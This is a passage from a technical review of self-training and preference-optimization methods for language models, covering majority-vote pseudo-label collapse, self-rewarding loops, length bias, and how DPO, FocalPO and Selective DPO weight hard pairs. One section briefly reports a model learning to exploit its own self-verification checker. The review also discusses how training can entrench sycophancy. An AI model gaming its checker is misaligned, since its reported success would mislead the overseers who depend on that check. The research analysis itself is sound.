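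A majority-vote run on 32 problems, chosen because the initial vote was wrong, gives broader evidence. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet accuracy rose on two competition benchmarks. The model is very unlikely to have learned mathematics from the wrong labels, so the gain must come from something more general. Training may teach the model the expected answer format, an explanation that He and colleagues cite for early gains of this kind.

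In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong labels cause large runs to collapse, even if they are mostly harmless in a run this small. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with true labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. With unfiltered majority-vote labels, performance improved and then deteriorated rapidly, and the labels' accuracy was already falling before the sharp drop. Removing the wrong labels stabilized training. This is good evidence that they cause the collapse, though removing them probably also took out many of the problems on which the model was least certain.

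### How collapse spreads from problem to problem

Falling label accuracy is hard to reconcile with the sharpening theorem. If each problem kept its initial winner, the share of correct votes would stay constant, so its collapse towards zero means that the winners are changing. The theorem also does not predict the effect of training-set size. When He and colleagues held the number of updates at 600, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed.

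Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that many problems share. Some parameters affect only one problem, but others push every answer the same way, for example towards a particular number or format. In a simplified model with two possible answers and votes among three samples, the log-odds $z_i$ on problem $i$ change at the rate

$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

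where $p$ is the probability that corresponds to $z_i$, $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ is the number of problems and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameters. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It is divided by $N$ because each problem receives only a fraction of the updates. The second is a push common to all problems, proportional to the average of $F$ over them.

If half the problems lean each way, the average is zero and there is no common push. Sampling noise creates a slight imbalance, which then grows for as long as the problems remain undecided, with probabilities between about 21 and 79 per cent. In a large training set each problem sharpens slowly and stays undecided for longer, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Eventually it can overturn the votes on problems that leaned the other way. The critical number of problems is roughly

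$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big[F^\star/F(a)\big]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ is the starting log-odds and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value $F$ can take.

In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and the model initially giving its preferred answer to each problem with 62 per cent probability, the threshold was about 536 problems. With many more problems than that, the model came to give the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell from the initial vote's 80 per cent to 50 per cent, which is chance level. The threshold is close to the one He and colleagues observed, but this is a coincidence, since Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

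Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a task that compares sums of digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding the direction back restored the collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in this network, but predictions of which runs would collapse were right in only 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. In one group of 42 runs, the initial network had almost no undecided problems, yet 17 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

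In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that language models fail in a similar way. As performance collapsed under majority-vote rewards, the number of different final answers in each batch dropped quickly, until the model gave one answer to whole batches of unrelated problems. Their remedy still rewards common answers but blocks updates on the answer tokens, so training can raise the reward only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer. It also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward proportional to each answer's frequency.

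Training stayed stable on all three models tested. On the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over nine benchmarks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 41.4 for the best checkpoint of majority voting and 43.9 for true labels. The method prevents one shortcut but adds no information about which answers are right, so a consistent misconception would still receive a high reward.

### Models that grade their own answers

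Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024 to extend self-training to requests without a single correct answer. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, describe the loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, under instructions to act as a judge, scores each answer.
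3. A higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Training a model on its own judgements is meant to improve its judging as well as its answers, so that each round produces better labels. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the judgements were at least coherent. A model trained with DPO can judge answers in two ways, by being prompted to or through its implicit reward. In three rounds with Mistral-7B, the two methods disagreed on between 48 and 53 per cent of pairs, about as often as they would by chance. When one answer is definitely better, only one of two disagreeing judgements can be right, so if the methods disagree on half of such pairs, their average accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent and may be much lower.

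In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) examine a variant for models of about 7 billion parameters, which they found too weak to judge well from a prompt. The variant instead labels whichever of two answers has the higher implicit reward as the chosen one. Every pair is therefore easy by construction, as with a classifier's pseudo-labels.

The labels are also overconfident. Even if two answers are equally good, the model must label one of them better, and DPO treats a tiny difference in implicit reward as a definite preference. So noise in one round's ranking can become a firm preference in the next round.

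CREAM softens the labels. It ranks each set of answers twice, with the current model and with the model from the previous round, and converts the average agreement between the rankings into a number $C$ between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The second term is the loss with the labels swapped. For a single pair, the sum is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, so widening the margin beyond that point no longer lowers the loss. This margin is zero when $C$ is 0.5 and about 2.4 when $C$ is 0.92.

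The experiments started from two models fine-tuned on about 3,400 human-written examples, followed by two rounds of self-labelling. The average accuracies on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model and source of labels | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.35 | 48.83 | 50.51 |
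| Llama-2, external reward model | 49.35 | 58.86 | 59.35 |
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 |
| Llama-3, external reward model | 80.24 | 83.09 | 82.12 |

For the weaker model, softer labels prevented the damage but produced little improvement, whereas labels from an external reward model raised its score by ten points, though that reward model also used the tests' own answer labels. The stronger model did not deteriorate much even when trained on its own unsoftened labels, and with CREAM it scored higher than the version trained on external labels.

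Agreement between successive versions of a model helps detect noise but is poor at detecting bias. If both versions favour flattering answers, their rankings will agree, $C$ will be high and the flattering answers will get confident labels. Zhou and colleagues' remedy trains the prompted judge and the implicit reward to agree, and uses only the pairs on which they do. This improved the model's win rate in a standard comparison, but it also cannot detect an error that both judges share.

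### The growing preference for long answers

Length is a clear case of a shared bias because it is easy to measure. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the implicit rewards of models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, to label new answers. The models' labels were far more biased towards length than the labels they had learned from. In the first round of self-made pairs, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, while in UltraFeedback the difference was centred near zero.

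Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the pairs. They took the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers, which exaggerates any tendency in the scores. Implicit reward also adds up over tokens, so a small average gain per token gives a long answer a high total. Whatever the cause, training the next round on these pairs makes long answers more likely, and the cycle can repeat.

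Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length from each score before choosing the pairs, and adjusted the penalty until the average difference in length was close to zero (−21 characters). They also mixed in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs so that the model relied less on its own labels. With both changes, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a strong model compares answers, rose by 8.0 percentage points for one starting model and 9.4 for another. Self-labelling can therefore improve a model once developers have found and removed a bias. The length penalty worked because the researchers knew to look for length, and few other biases are as easy to measure.

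### A theoretical case for self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repeated rounds make training robust to a poor starting model. In their analysis, an answer's reward is the log of its probability under the current model. Putting this into the exact solution, with the current model as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

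Each round multiplies the log-odds between two answers by $1+1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a 60 to 40 split becomes 69 to 31 after one round, 84 to 16 after two, and 96 to 4 after three. A majority vote instead adds $1/\beta$ to the log-odds each round.

The main theorem concerns how confident the model becomes. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$ in round $t$, and let $\kappa_0$ be the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)$ over prompts, which is large if the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

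$$\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{T-1}}}\;\right]$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a bad start and protects against a flawed model amplifying its biases.

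The bound does not support the claim about bias. The theorem defines the "optimal" answer as the one to which the trained model assigns the highest probability, so a model that becomes certain of a falsehood fully satisfies the guarantee. The effect of low initial confidence fades, but the effect of initial preferences remains, because the ideal update never changes the top answer. The same is true in the sharpening theorem for majority votes.

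Even the claim about confidence is weaker than it looks. The assumption of a minimum confidence already rules out the worst starting models, because the definition of $c$ covers the starting model too and so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. After just one round, the second term in the brackets is already no larger than the first, and further rounds can at most halve the total.

That minimum is also very small for long answers. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, a 100-token answer made of such tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. The bound is then informative only with far more than 38,000 pairs per round. The analysis also assumes that all answers have the same length, so it does not cover the drift towards very short answers that He and colleagues observed when they rewarded total probability.

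According to the theory, self-rewarding can work if a model's most likely answer tends to be better than a random sample from it, because training then makes the model give that answer more often. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning in which log-probability was a better reward than a trained reward model. However, the training loop provides no way to check whether the starting model's most likely answers are in fact better.

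### Limiting the loop and adding outside information

The simplest precaution is to train on few problems. He et al. let the model practise on the 40 problems of one competition without seeing the answers. Accuracy rose on that competition and on another, and the model did not collapse. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had diverged from the reference model about half as much as it did after training on 512. But training on a small set does not correct the mistakes in it, as the results on the 32 problems with wrong votes showed. According to Ding, the safe number also depends on the model's initial confidence and on how strongly the problems are connected, so 128 is not a general limit.

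A few true labels can help more, provided they go to the right problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the training signal is a score for each solution, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a true label as the distance between the scores it would give and the scores the vote gives.

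If five of eight solutions share a wrong answer, two are right and one has a different wrong answer, the distance is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the true label gives every solution the same score, and the distance is only 2.8. Labels are therefore most valuable when the model sometimes finds the right answer but more of its solutions agree on a wrong one.

Because this distance depends on the true answer, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, keeps the votes that look reliable, buys true labels for the problems with the highest predicted value and drops the rest. With true labels for 20 per cent of problems, the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were, in per cent:

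| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true at random, rest by vote | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| CARE, 20% true | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the rest still caused collapse. Several selection methods did better when the researchers discarded the voted labels and trained only on the true ones, so part of CARE's advantage comes from leaving out voted labels.

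True labels may not be necessary where a program can check answers. Running code against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker gives a result that does not depend on the model's beliefs. He et al. also tried a less independent check on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression and then, given a second prompt, judged whether it was correct. Checking an expression takes only simple arithmetic, even though finding a correct one is hard.

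This self-verification worked much better than rewarding confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently as the model learned to exploit its own checker, but recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The quality of the checker still mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent.

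## How preference losses weight easy and hard pairs

Labels from outside a model can contradict its existing preferences, but their effect depends on how much weight the loss gives each pair. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Some newer methods discount or discard those pairs and reportedly produce better chat models. If a pair is hard because it contradicts one of the model's biases, discounting it could preserve the bias.

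### The weight inside DPO

Let $m$ be a pair's margin and $p=\sigma(m)$ the model's probability, judged by implicit reward, that the chosen answer wins. The DPO loss on the pair is $-\log p$. Since the slope of $p$ with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$, the loss falls as the margin widens at the rate

$$-\frac{d}{dm}\big(-\log p\big)=\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p)=1-p$$

This rate is the pair's weight, which sets how hard a training step pushes to widen the margin. A pair that the model ranks wrongly with 90 per cent confidence gets a weight of 0.9, a tie gets 0.5, and one it ranks correctly with 90 per cent confidence gets 0.1.

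Hard pairs therefore get the most weight, but only if they are hard as measured by implicit reward. Implicit rewards start at zero, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, even one where the model favours the wrong answer 60 to 40.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, tested whether a model learns most from the heavily weighted pairs. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. At regular intervals during training, they split the pairs into thirds by weight and estimated whether a training step on each third would make the fully trained model's answers more likely. The top third did not consistently contribute more than the others. They conclude that the weight mainly limits overfitting, because it shrinks once a pair has a wide margin.

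### Why wrong rankings survive training

Chen and colleagues instead tracked whether the chosen answer was more likely than the rejected one under each model. They trained three models of different sizes with DPO on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and checked these rankings on 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia-2.8B run that they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. Rankings improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

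Released chat models show a similar shortfall. On one dataset, four of them ranked only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly by likelihood, or 53 to 54 per cent when likelihood was adjusted for length. The exact solution to the training objective would have ranked 93 to 99 per cent correctly without that adjustment, at the median of the $\beta$ values tried.

A short derivation shows why flipping a ranking is hard. Let $g$ be the log of how many times more likely the rejected answer is than the chosen one under the reference model, measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Let $s$ be the chosen answer's lead under the model in training, meaning its log-probability minus that of the rejected answer. The margin is then

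$$m=\beta\,(s+g)$$

The chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one when $s$ rises above zero. This happens when $m$ exceeds $\beta g$, or equivalently, when the loss on the pair falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$.

For the 60 to 40 question, $g$ is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the likelihood ranking flips once the margin exceeds about 0.04, which lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. Longer answers have much larger gaps. If both answers have 200 tokens and the rejected one is more likely by 0.1 nats per token, $g$ is 20, so the margin must exceed 2 and the loss must fall below 0.127. By then $p$ is 0.88 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. The weight starts to drop as soon as the margin turns positive, long before the ranking flips. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the required margin is only 0.2, but the log-odds between the answers must still move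 by 20 nats.

Meng and colleagues found that, of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, it ranked almost half wrongly by average log-probability.

Training can leave pairs wrongly ranked without entrenching a bias. If every pair gained the same margin, the pairs that started furthest behind would stay wrong, and the bias would only have been preserved. Chen and colleagues write that DPO "mostly increases the reward margin of already correctly ranked pairs", which sounds more like entrenchment, but they also found that margins grew on pairs that stayed wrong. Length also affects the rankings, because chosen answers are often longer and therefore less likely whatever the model favours. Comparing how much the margins changed for already correct pairs and for pairs that stayed wrong, among answers of similar length, would help separate these explanations.

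Flipping more rankings does not always produce a better model, either. In the same study, ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's) rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while accuracy kept rising.

### FocalPO's discount on hard pairs

Building on Chen and colleagues' result, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *FocalPO* that if DPO gives most weight to pairs it seldom corrects, that weight might be more useful on other pairs. This argument mixes two kinds of ranking, because the pairs DPO seldom corrects are those the model ranks wrongly by likelihood, while DPO's weights depend on implicit reward. The method could still work for other reasons.

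FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by $p^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FocalPO}}=-p^{\gamma}\log p$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin, as before, gives the weight

$$w(p)=(1-p)\,p^{\gamma}\,(1+\gamma\log p)$$

The weights below are calculated from this formula. Liu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.05$ in all their main experiments, and the last column shows the weights at a much stronger setting for comparison.

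| $p$ | DPO weight | FocalPO weight, $\gamma=0.05$ | FocalPO as a share of DPO, $\gamma=0.05$ | FocalPO weight, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.605 | 61% | −0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.710 | 79% | −0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 93% | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 99% | 0.081 |

At $\gamma=0.05$, FocalPO mostly reduces the weight of hard pairs and leaves that of easy ones almost unchanged. It still favours hard pairs overall. A pair at $p=0.1$ gets about seven times the weight of one at $p=0.9$, compared with nine times under DPO. Liu and colleagues describe the weights as highest for margins close to zero, but under the formula they peak near $p=0.1$, at a margin of about −2.2.

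The weight turns negative when $p$ is below $\exp(-1/\gamma)$. A training step then reduces the margin and makes a wrong ranking worse. As $p$ falls from 1, the loss rises from zero to a maximum at $p=\exp(-1/\gamma)$ and then falls back towards zero, so below that value of $p$ the model can reduce its loss by growing more certain of the opposite of the label.

At $\gamma=0.05$ the reversal threshold is about two in a billion, which corresponds to a margin of −20. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in one of the experiments, the log-odds would have to move 2,000 nats against the label to reach it, so the reversal has no practical effect. The threshold rises to 0.14 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.37 at $\gamma=1$, where the corresponding margin is −0.54. At $\gamma=1$ the loss is $-p\log p$, one of the two terms in the entropy of a two-way choice, and the update depends on the model's current ranking, much as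 in entropy minimization. Even at this setting, no pair starts below the threshold, because $p$ is 0.5 at the first step, but a pair could fall below it if updates on other pairs reduced its margin.

The reversal comes from an approximation. The original version of the loss was $-(1-p)^{-\gamma}\log p$, which Liu and colleagues replaced to simplify training. They also note that the negative power often produced invalid gradients. The weight for the original version is

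$$(1-p)^{-\gamma}\,\big[(1-p)+\gamma\,p\log p\big]$$

When $\gamma$ is at most 1, the bracket stays positive for every $p$ below 1 because $-\log p$ never exceeds $(1-p)/p$, so this loss does not reverse. At $\gamma=0.05$, its weight is 99.8 per cent of DPO's at $p=0.01$ and 107 per cent at $p=0.9$, so the original formula barely lowers the weight of hard pairs and slightly raises that of easy ones. The formula used in the experiments instead reduces the weight of hard pairs.

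### What the FocalPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared losses on an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both report how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4. TruthfulQA asks questions to which common misconceptions suggest a false answer, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The scores, in per cent, were:

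| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, before preference training | – | – | 51.7 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 48.2 | 33.1 | 56.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3, SimPO | 53.7 | 33.8 | 63.9 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3, FocalPO | 54.7 | 34.6 | 59.7 | 72.6 |
| Mistral, before preference training | – | – | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Mistral, DPO | 20.6 | 16.4 | 53.1 | 31.8 |
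| Mistral, SimPO | 21.5 | 17.0 | 50.8 | 31.5 |
| Mistral, FocalPO | 22.5 | 17.1 | 55.0 | 33.0 |

FocalPO beat DPO on both chat benchmarks, but its leads on Arena-Hard were only 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so sampling error alone is about two points for a score near 33 per cent. The 6.5-point gain for Llama-3 on AlpacaEval 2 is more convincing.

Of these tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring false beliefs acquired in pretraining. FocalPO scored higher than DPO on it with both models, whereas it should have scored lower if discounting hard pairs protected such beliefs. This is evidence against strong entrenchment at $\gamma=0.05$, but it is not very direct, because few of the general-purpose training pairs may have challenged the misconceptions in the test.

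Another experiment reversed FocalPO's emphasis by multiplying the DPO loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$ with $\gamma=1$. The model did worse than DPO, and Liu and colleagues concluded that learning from correctly ranked pairs is more useful. But the reversed loss changes the weights much more than FocalPO does. By the same kind of calculation, it cuts a pair at $p=0.9$ to 19 per cent of its DPO weight, whereas FocalPO cuts a pair at $p=0.1$ only to 79 per cent. The experiment shows that nearly ignoring easy pairs can be harmful, but it doesn't show that a mild emphasis on hard pairs would be.

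### Discarding the hardest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed hard pairs altogether. Their method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

1. Split the preference data at random into two halves and train a separate model on each with DPO.
2. Use each model to calculate the DPO loss on the half that it did not see.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
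4. Discard the pairs with the highest average loss, usually half of them, and train a fresh model on the rest, from easiest to hardest.

The loss on unseen pairs is a proxy for how long a model needs to learn them. Gao and colleagues measured that time directly for 300 test pairs by finding the step after which each pair's margin stayed above 0.4. The two measures correlated at about 0.93 in each of four models. Different models also learned the pairs in a similar order, even when trained on different data. Difficulty measured this way therefore depends largely on the pairs themselves, or on something the models share.

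Selective DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 to 27.1 per cent for a Mistral model and from 18.2 to 24.9 per cent for a Llama-3 model. Unadjusted win rates rose more, partly because the method favours longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

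The Mistral model made this gain but did worse at mathematics, scoring 14.5 per cent on GSM8K compared with 30.4 after ordinary DPO. The hard pairs left out of training had included many mathematics problems, but the model also often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6.

On TruthfulQA, Selective DPO scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower than ordinary DPO for three of four models and 2.9 points higher for the fourth. All four still scored higher than before preference training. The three lower scores are consistent with Selective DPO correcting misconceptions slightly less, but the differences are small, and the Mistral model trained on 60 per cent of the pairs scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO.

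In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested Selective DPO with a newer judge model and got less favourable results. On an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model, Selective DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 3.3 per cent, against 19.5 for DPO. It scored slightly below DPO on two models without earlier preference training and slightly above it on a third. The large gains from dropping hard pairs may therefore depend on the model, the data or the judge.

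### Noise, capacity or contradiction

One argument for discarding hard pairs is that many have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs by reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The test makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30 per cent were wrong, reversing every label would make 70 per cent wrong, so performance could still drop.

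A more selective correction, which reversed only the labels that a reward model identified as mistakes, improved DPO's length-adjusted win rate by less than one percentage point on each of two models. Yet when Gao and colleagues read the three pairs with the highest loss, they judged two to be mislabelled. In one of these, the hardest pair, the chosen answer was long and gushing and the rejected one was a plain "Yes". The easiest pairs had the opposite pattern, with a clear chosen answer and a gushing rejected one, so the hardest pair was hard partly because its label contradicted the others.

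A second defence is that some pairs are correctly labelled but too difficult for the model. Gao and colleagues found such pairs around the point where adding more data began to do harm, on tasks such as adding a fifteen-digit number and translating from Japanese into Filipino. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and estimated the best share of the data to keep, which rose from 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one. This suggests that larger models can learn from many of the discarded pairs, although they might just tolerate noisy labels better.

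Pang and colleagues found that a different loss can extract some of this information. They call a pair difficult if its two answers received similar quality scores, so difficulty depends on the labeller, not on the model being trained. DPO worked better on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps than on 5,000 with small ones. They then trained with DPO on most of the data and used the roughly 7,400 closest pairs only for SFT on the chosen answers. For a Llama-3 model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4 to 14.4 per cent but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.4 to 16.6. When they moved about half of the pairs to SFT, the AlpacaEval score dropped to 3.8. Hard pairs can therefore be useful, but the benefit depends on the benchmark and on how many pairs are moved to SFT.

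Both defences have some support, but neither applies well to biases. A small model may be unable to add very large numbers, but a model that agrees with a user's mistake may be able to give the right answer. If a pair is hard because the model tends to agree with users, neither noise nor capacity is a reason to discard it. *PORT* (2026), which proposes weights for individual tokens, separates the error caused by noisy labels from the error caused by reweighting. Discounting hard pairs can reduce the first error while increasing the second.

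### When weighting would entrench a bias

Suppose many raters compare two answers, $a$ and $b$, and a share $q$ prefers $a$. Votes for $a$ have weight $w_a$ in the loss, and votes for $b$ have weight $w_b$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the margin between $a$ and $b$ that minimizes the loss:

$$m^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{w_a}{w_b}$$

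The first term is the margin that ordinary DPO would learn, and the second is a shift caused by unequal weights, which is zero when both kinds of vote have the same weight. *TUR-DPO* (2026) similarly finds that training can still recover the true share of votes if, for a given pair, the weight does not depend on the label. It warns that this condition may fail in practice, because labellers can make more mistakes on hard pairs, and therefore sets a minimum weight.

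In the running example, a model starts with a 60 per cent probability of giving the wrong answer, and 55 per cent of raters prefer the right one. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and all votes weighted equally, training lowers the probability of the wrong answer to 17 per cent. If the loss gives 30 per cent less weight to every vote against the answer that the model initially found more likely, that probability rises to 88 per cent. Under the same rule, a model that started with a 40 per cent probability of the wrong answer would end at 0.3 per cent. The raters' votes are identical in both cases, so this is entrenchment, and a modest discount is enough to cause it. A discount above 18 per cent overturns a 55 to 45 majority, and one above 57 per cent overturns a 70 to 30 majority.

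FocalPO weights pairs by implicit reward, which starts at zero whatever the model's initial leaning, so it does not use this rule. When votes on a pair are close to evenly split, the margin at which the two sides balance is about 11 per cent wider under FocalPO with $\gamma=0.05$ than under DPO. In the running example, the wrong answer would fall to 14 per cent instead of 17. FocalPO therefore slightly exaggerates the majority among the labels, even when that majority opposes the prior.

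Larger values of $\gamma$ could make training unstable. When $\gamma$ is above about 0.42, a tie no longer keeps the margin at zero, and a small early movement away from zero grows. The prior might then affect the outcome indirectly, if the model learned pairs that fit its existing tendencies sooner than others. These calculations treat each pair separately, so they cannot measure how strong that effect would be in a real network.

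Selective DPO's difficulty scores also depend on more than the pretrained prior, because the models that compute them have already trained on half of the preference data. If the labels consistently oppose a pretrained bias, those models may learn to predict them, and the pairs will count as easy. Pairs whose labels oppose the bias are more likely to be filtered out if they are rare. Suppose most pairs reward warm, agreeable answers and a few reward correcting the user. The scoring models may predict the wrong winner in those few pairs, and the filter would then discard them.

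### Losses that depend on the prior from the first step

SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues introduced, has no reference model. With $\ell(y)$ for an answer's average log-probability per token, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]-t\big)$$

Here $\beta$ scales the difference in log-probability and does not penalize distance from a reference model. The target $t$ is the lead that the loss asks the chosen answer to have. Meng and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $t$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The weight of a pair is

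$$\sigma\big(t-\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big)$$

The prior affects this weight from the first step. With $\beta=2$ and $t=1$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.80 if the chosen answer is less likely than the rejected one by 0.2 nats per token, and 0.65 if it is more likely by the same amount. DPO would start both pairs at 0.5. SimPO thus gives more weight to labels that contradict the model's likelihood ranking, whereas entrenchment would require more weight on labels that agree with it.

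Liu and colleagues say that SimPO's target reduces the emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs, which is true in relative terms. In the same example, the target raises both weights, but it raises the easy pair's more. Without the target, the weights would be 0.60 for the hard pair and 0.40 for the easy one, so the hard pair would count 1.5 times as much instead of 1.2 times.

SimPO's ideal solution for a single pair also does not depend on the prior. If the two answers in the running example are one token long and raters split evenly, SimPO would move the model from a 60-40 split to an even one, while DPO would leave it at 60-40. Real training erases less of the prior. Meng and colleagues found that a small learning rate and varied data kept the trained model fairly close to its starting point.

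*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimization (WPO) as multiplying the DPO loss by a weight that is larger for pairs whose answers are more likely under the current model. This is meant to make an existing dataset resemble answers that the model might write itself. The weight depends on both answers, so swapping the labels does not change it, and WPO does not directly favour labels that agree with the model. But if the model rarely contradicts users, pairs that include a contradiction will have less influence, whichever answer the label favours. That could slow the correction of sycophancy without reversing it.

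A loss can also include a prior that is independent of the trained model's beliefs. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores from an outside reward model. This reduces the penalty on a rejected answer that the reward model scores almost as high as the chosen one.

### The missing measurement

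No published work appears to measure social bias or sycophancy under a loss that favours easy pairs. *FocalPO* and the study of Selective DPO do not directly test diversity either. Gao and colleagues found that the model trained with Selective DPO assigned higher probabilities to its own answers than the DPO model did, which they interpreted as greater confidence. It could also mean that the model's answers to the same prompt would vary less.

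The closest result on sycophancy comes from *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which used ordinary DPO to train a comparison model, Qwen3-8B, for three epochs on preferences inferred from human responses. Training measurements showed that the model was learning the pairs, but on one of two test sets it failed to match the target rate for endorsing users' actions. Tests of pair weighting therefore need to examine a model's answers as well as how it ranks training pairs.

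A suitable experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model to agree with users' mistaken claims and another to correct them, then train both on the same preference pairs, with separate runs for DPO, FocalPO at several values of $\gamma$, and Selective DPO. Another run would discard half of the pairs at random, to separate the effect of dropping hard pairs from the effect of using less data.

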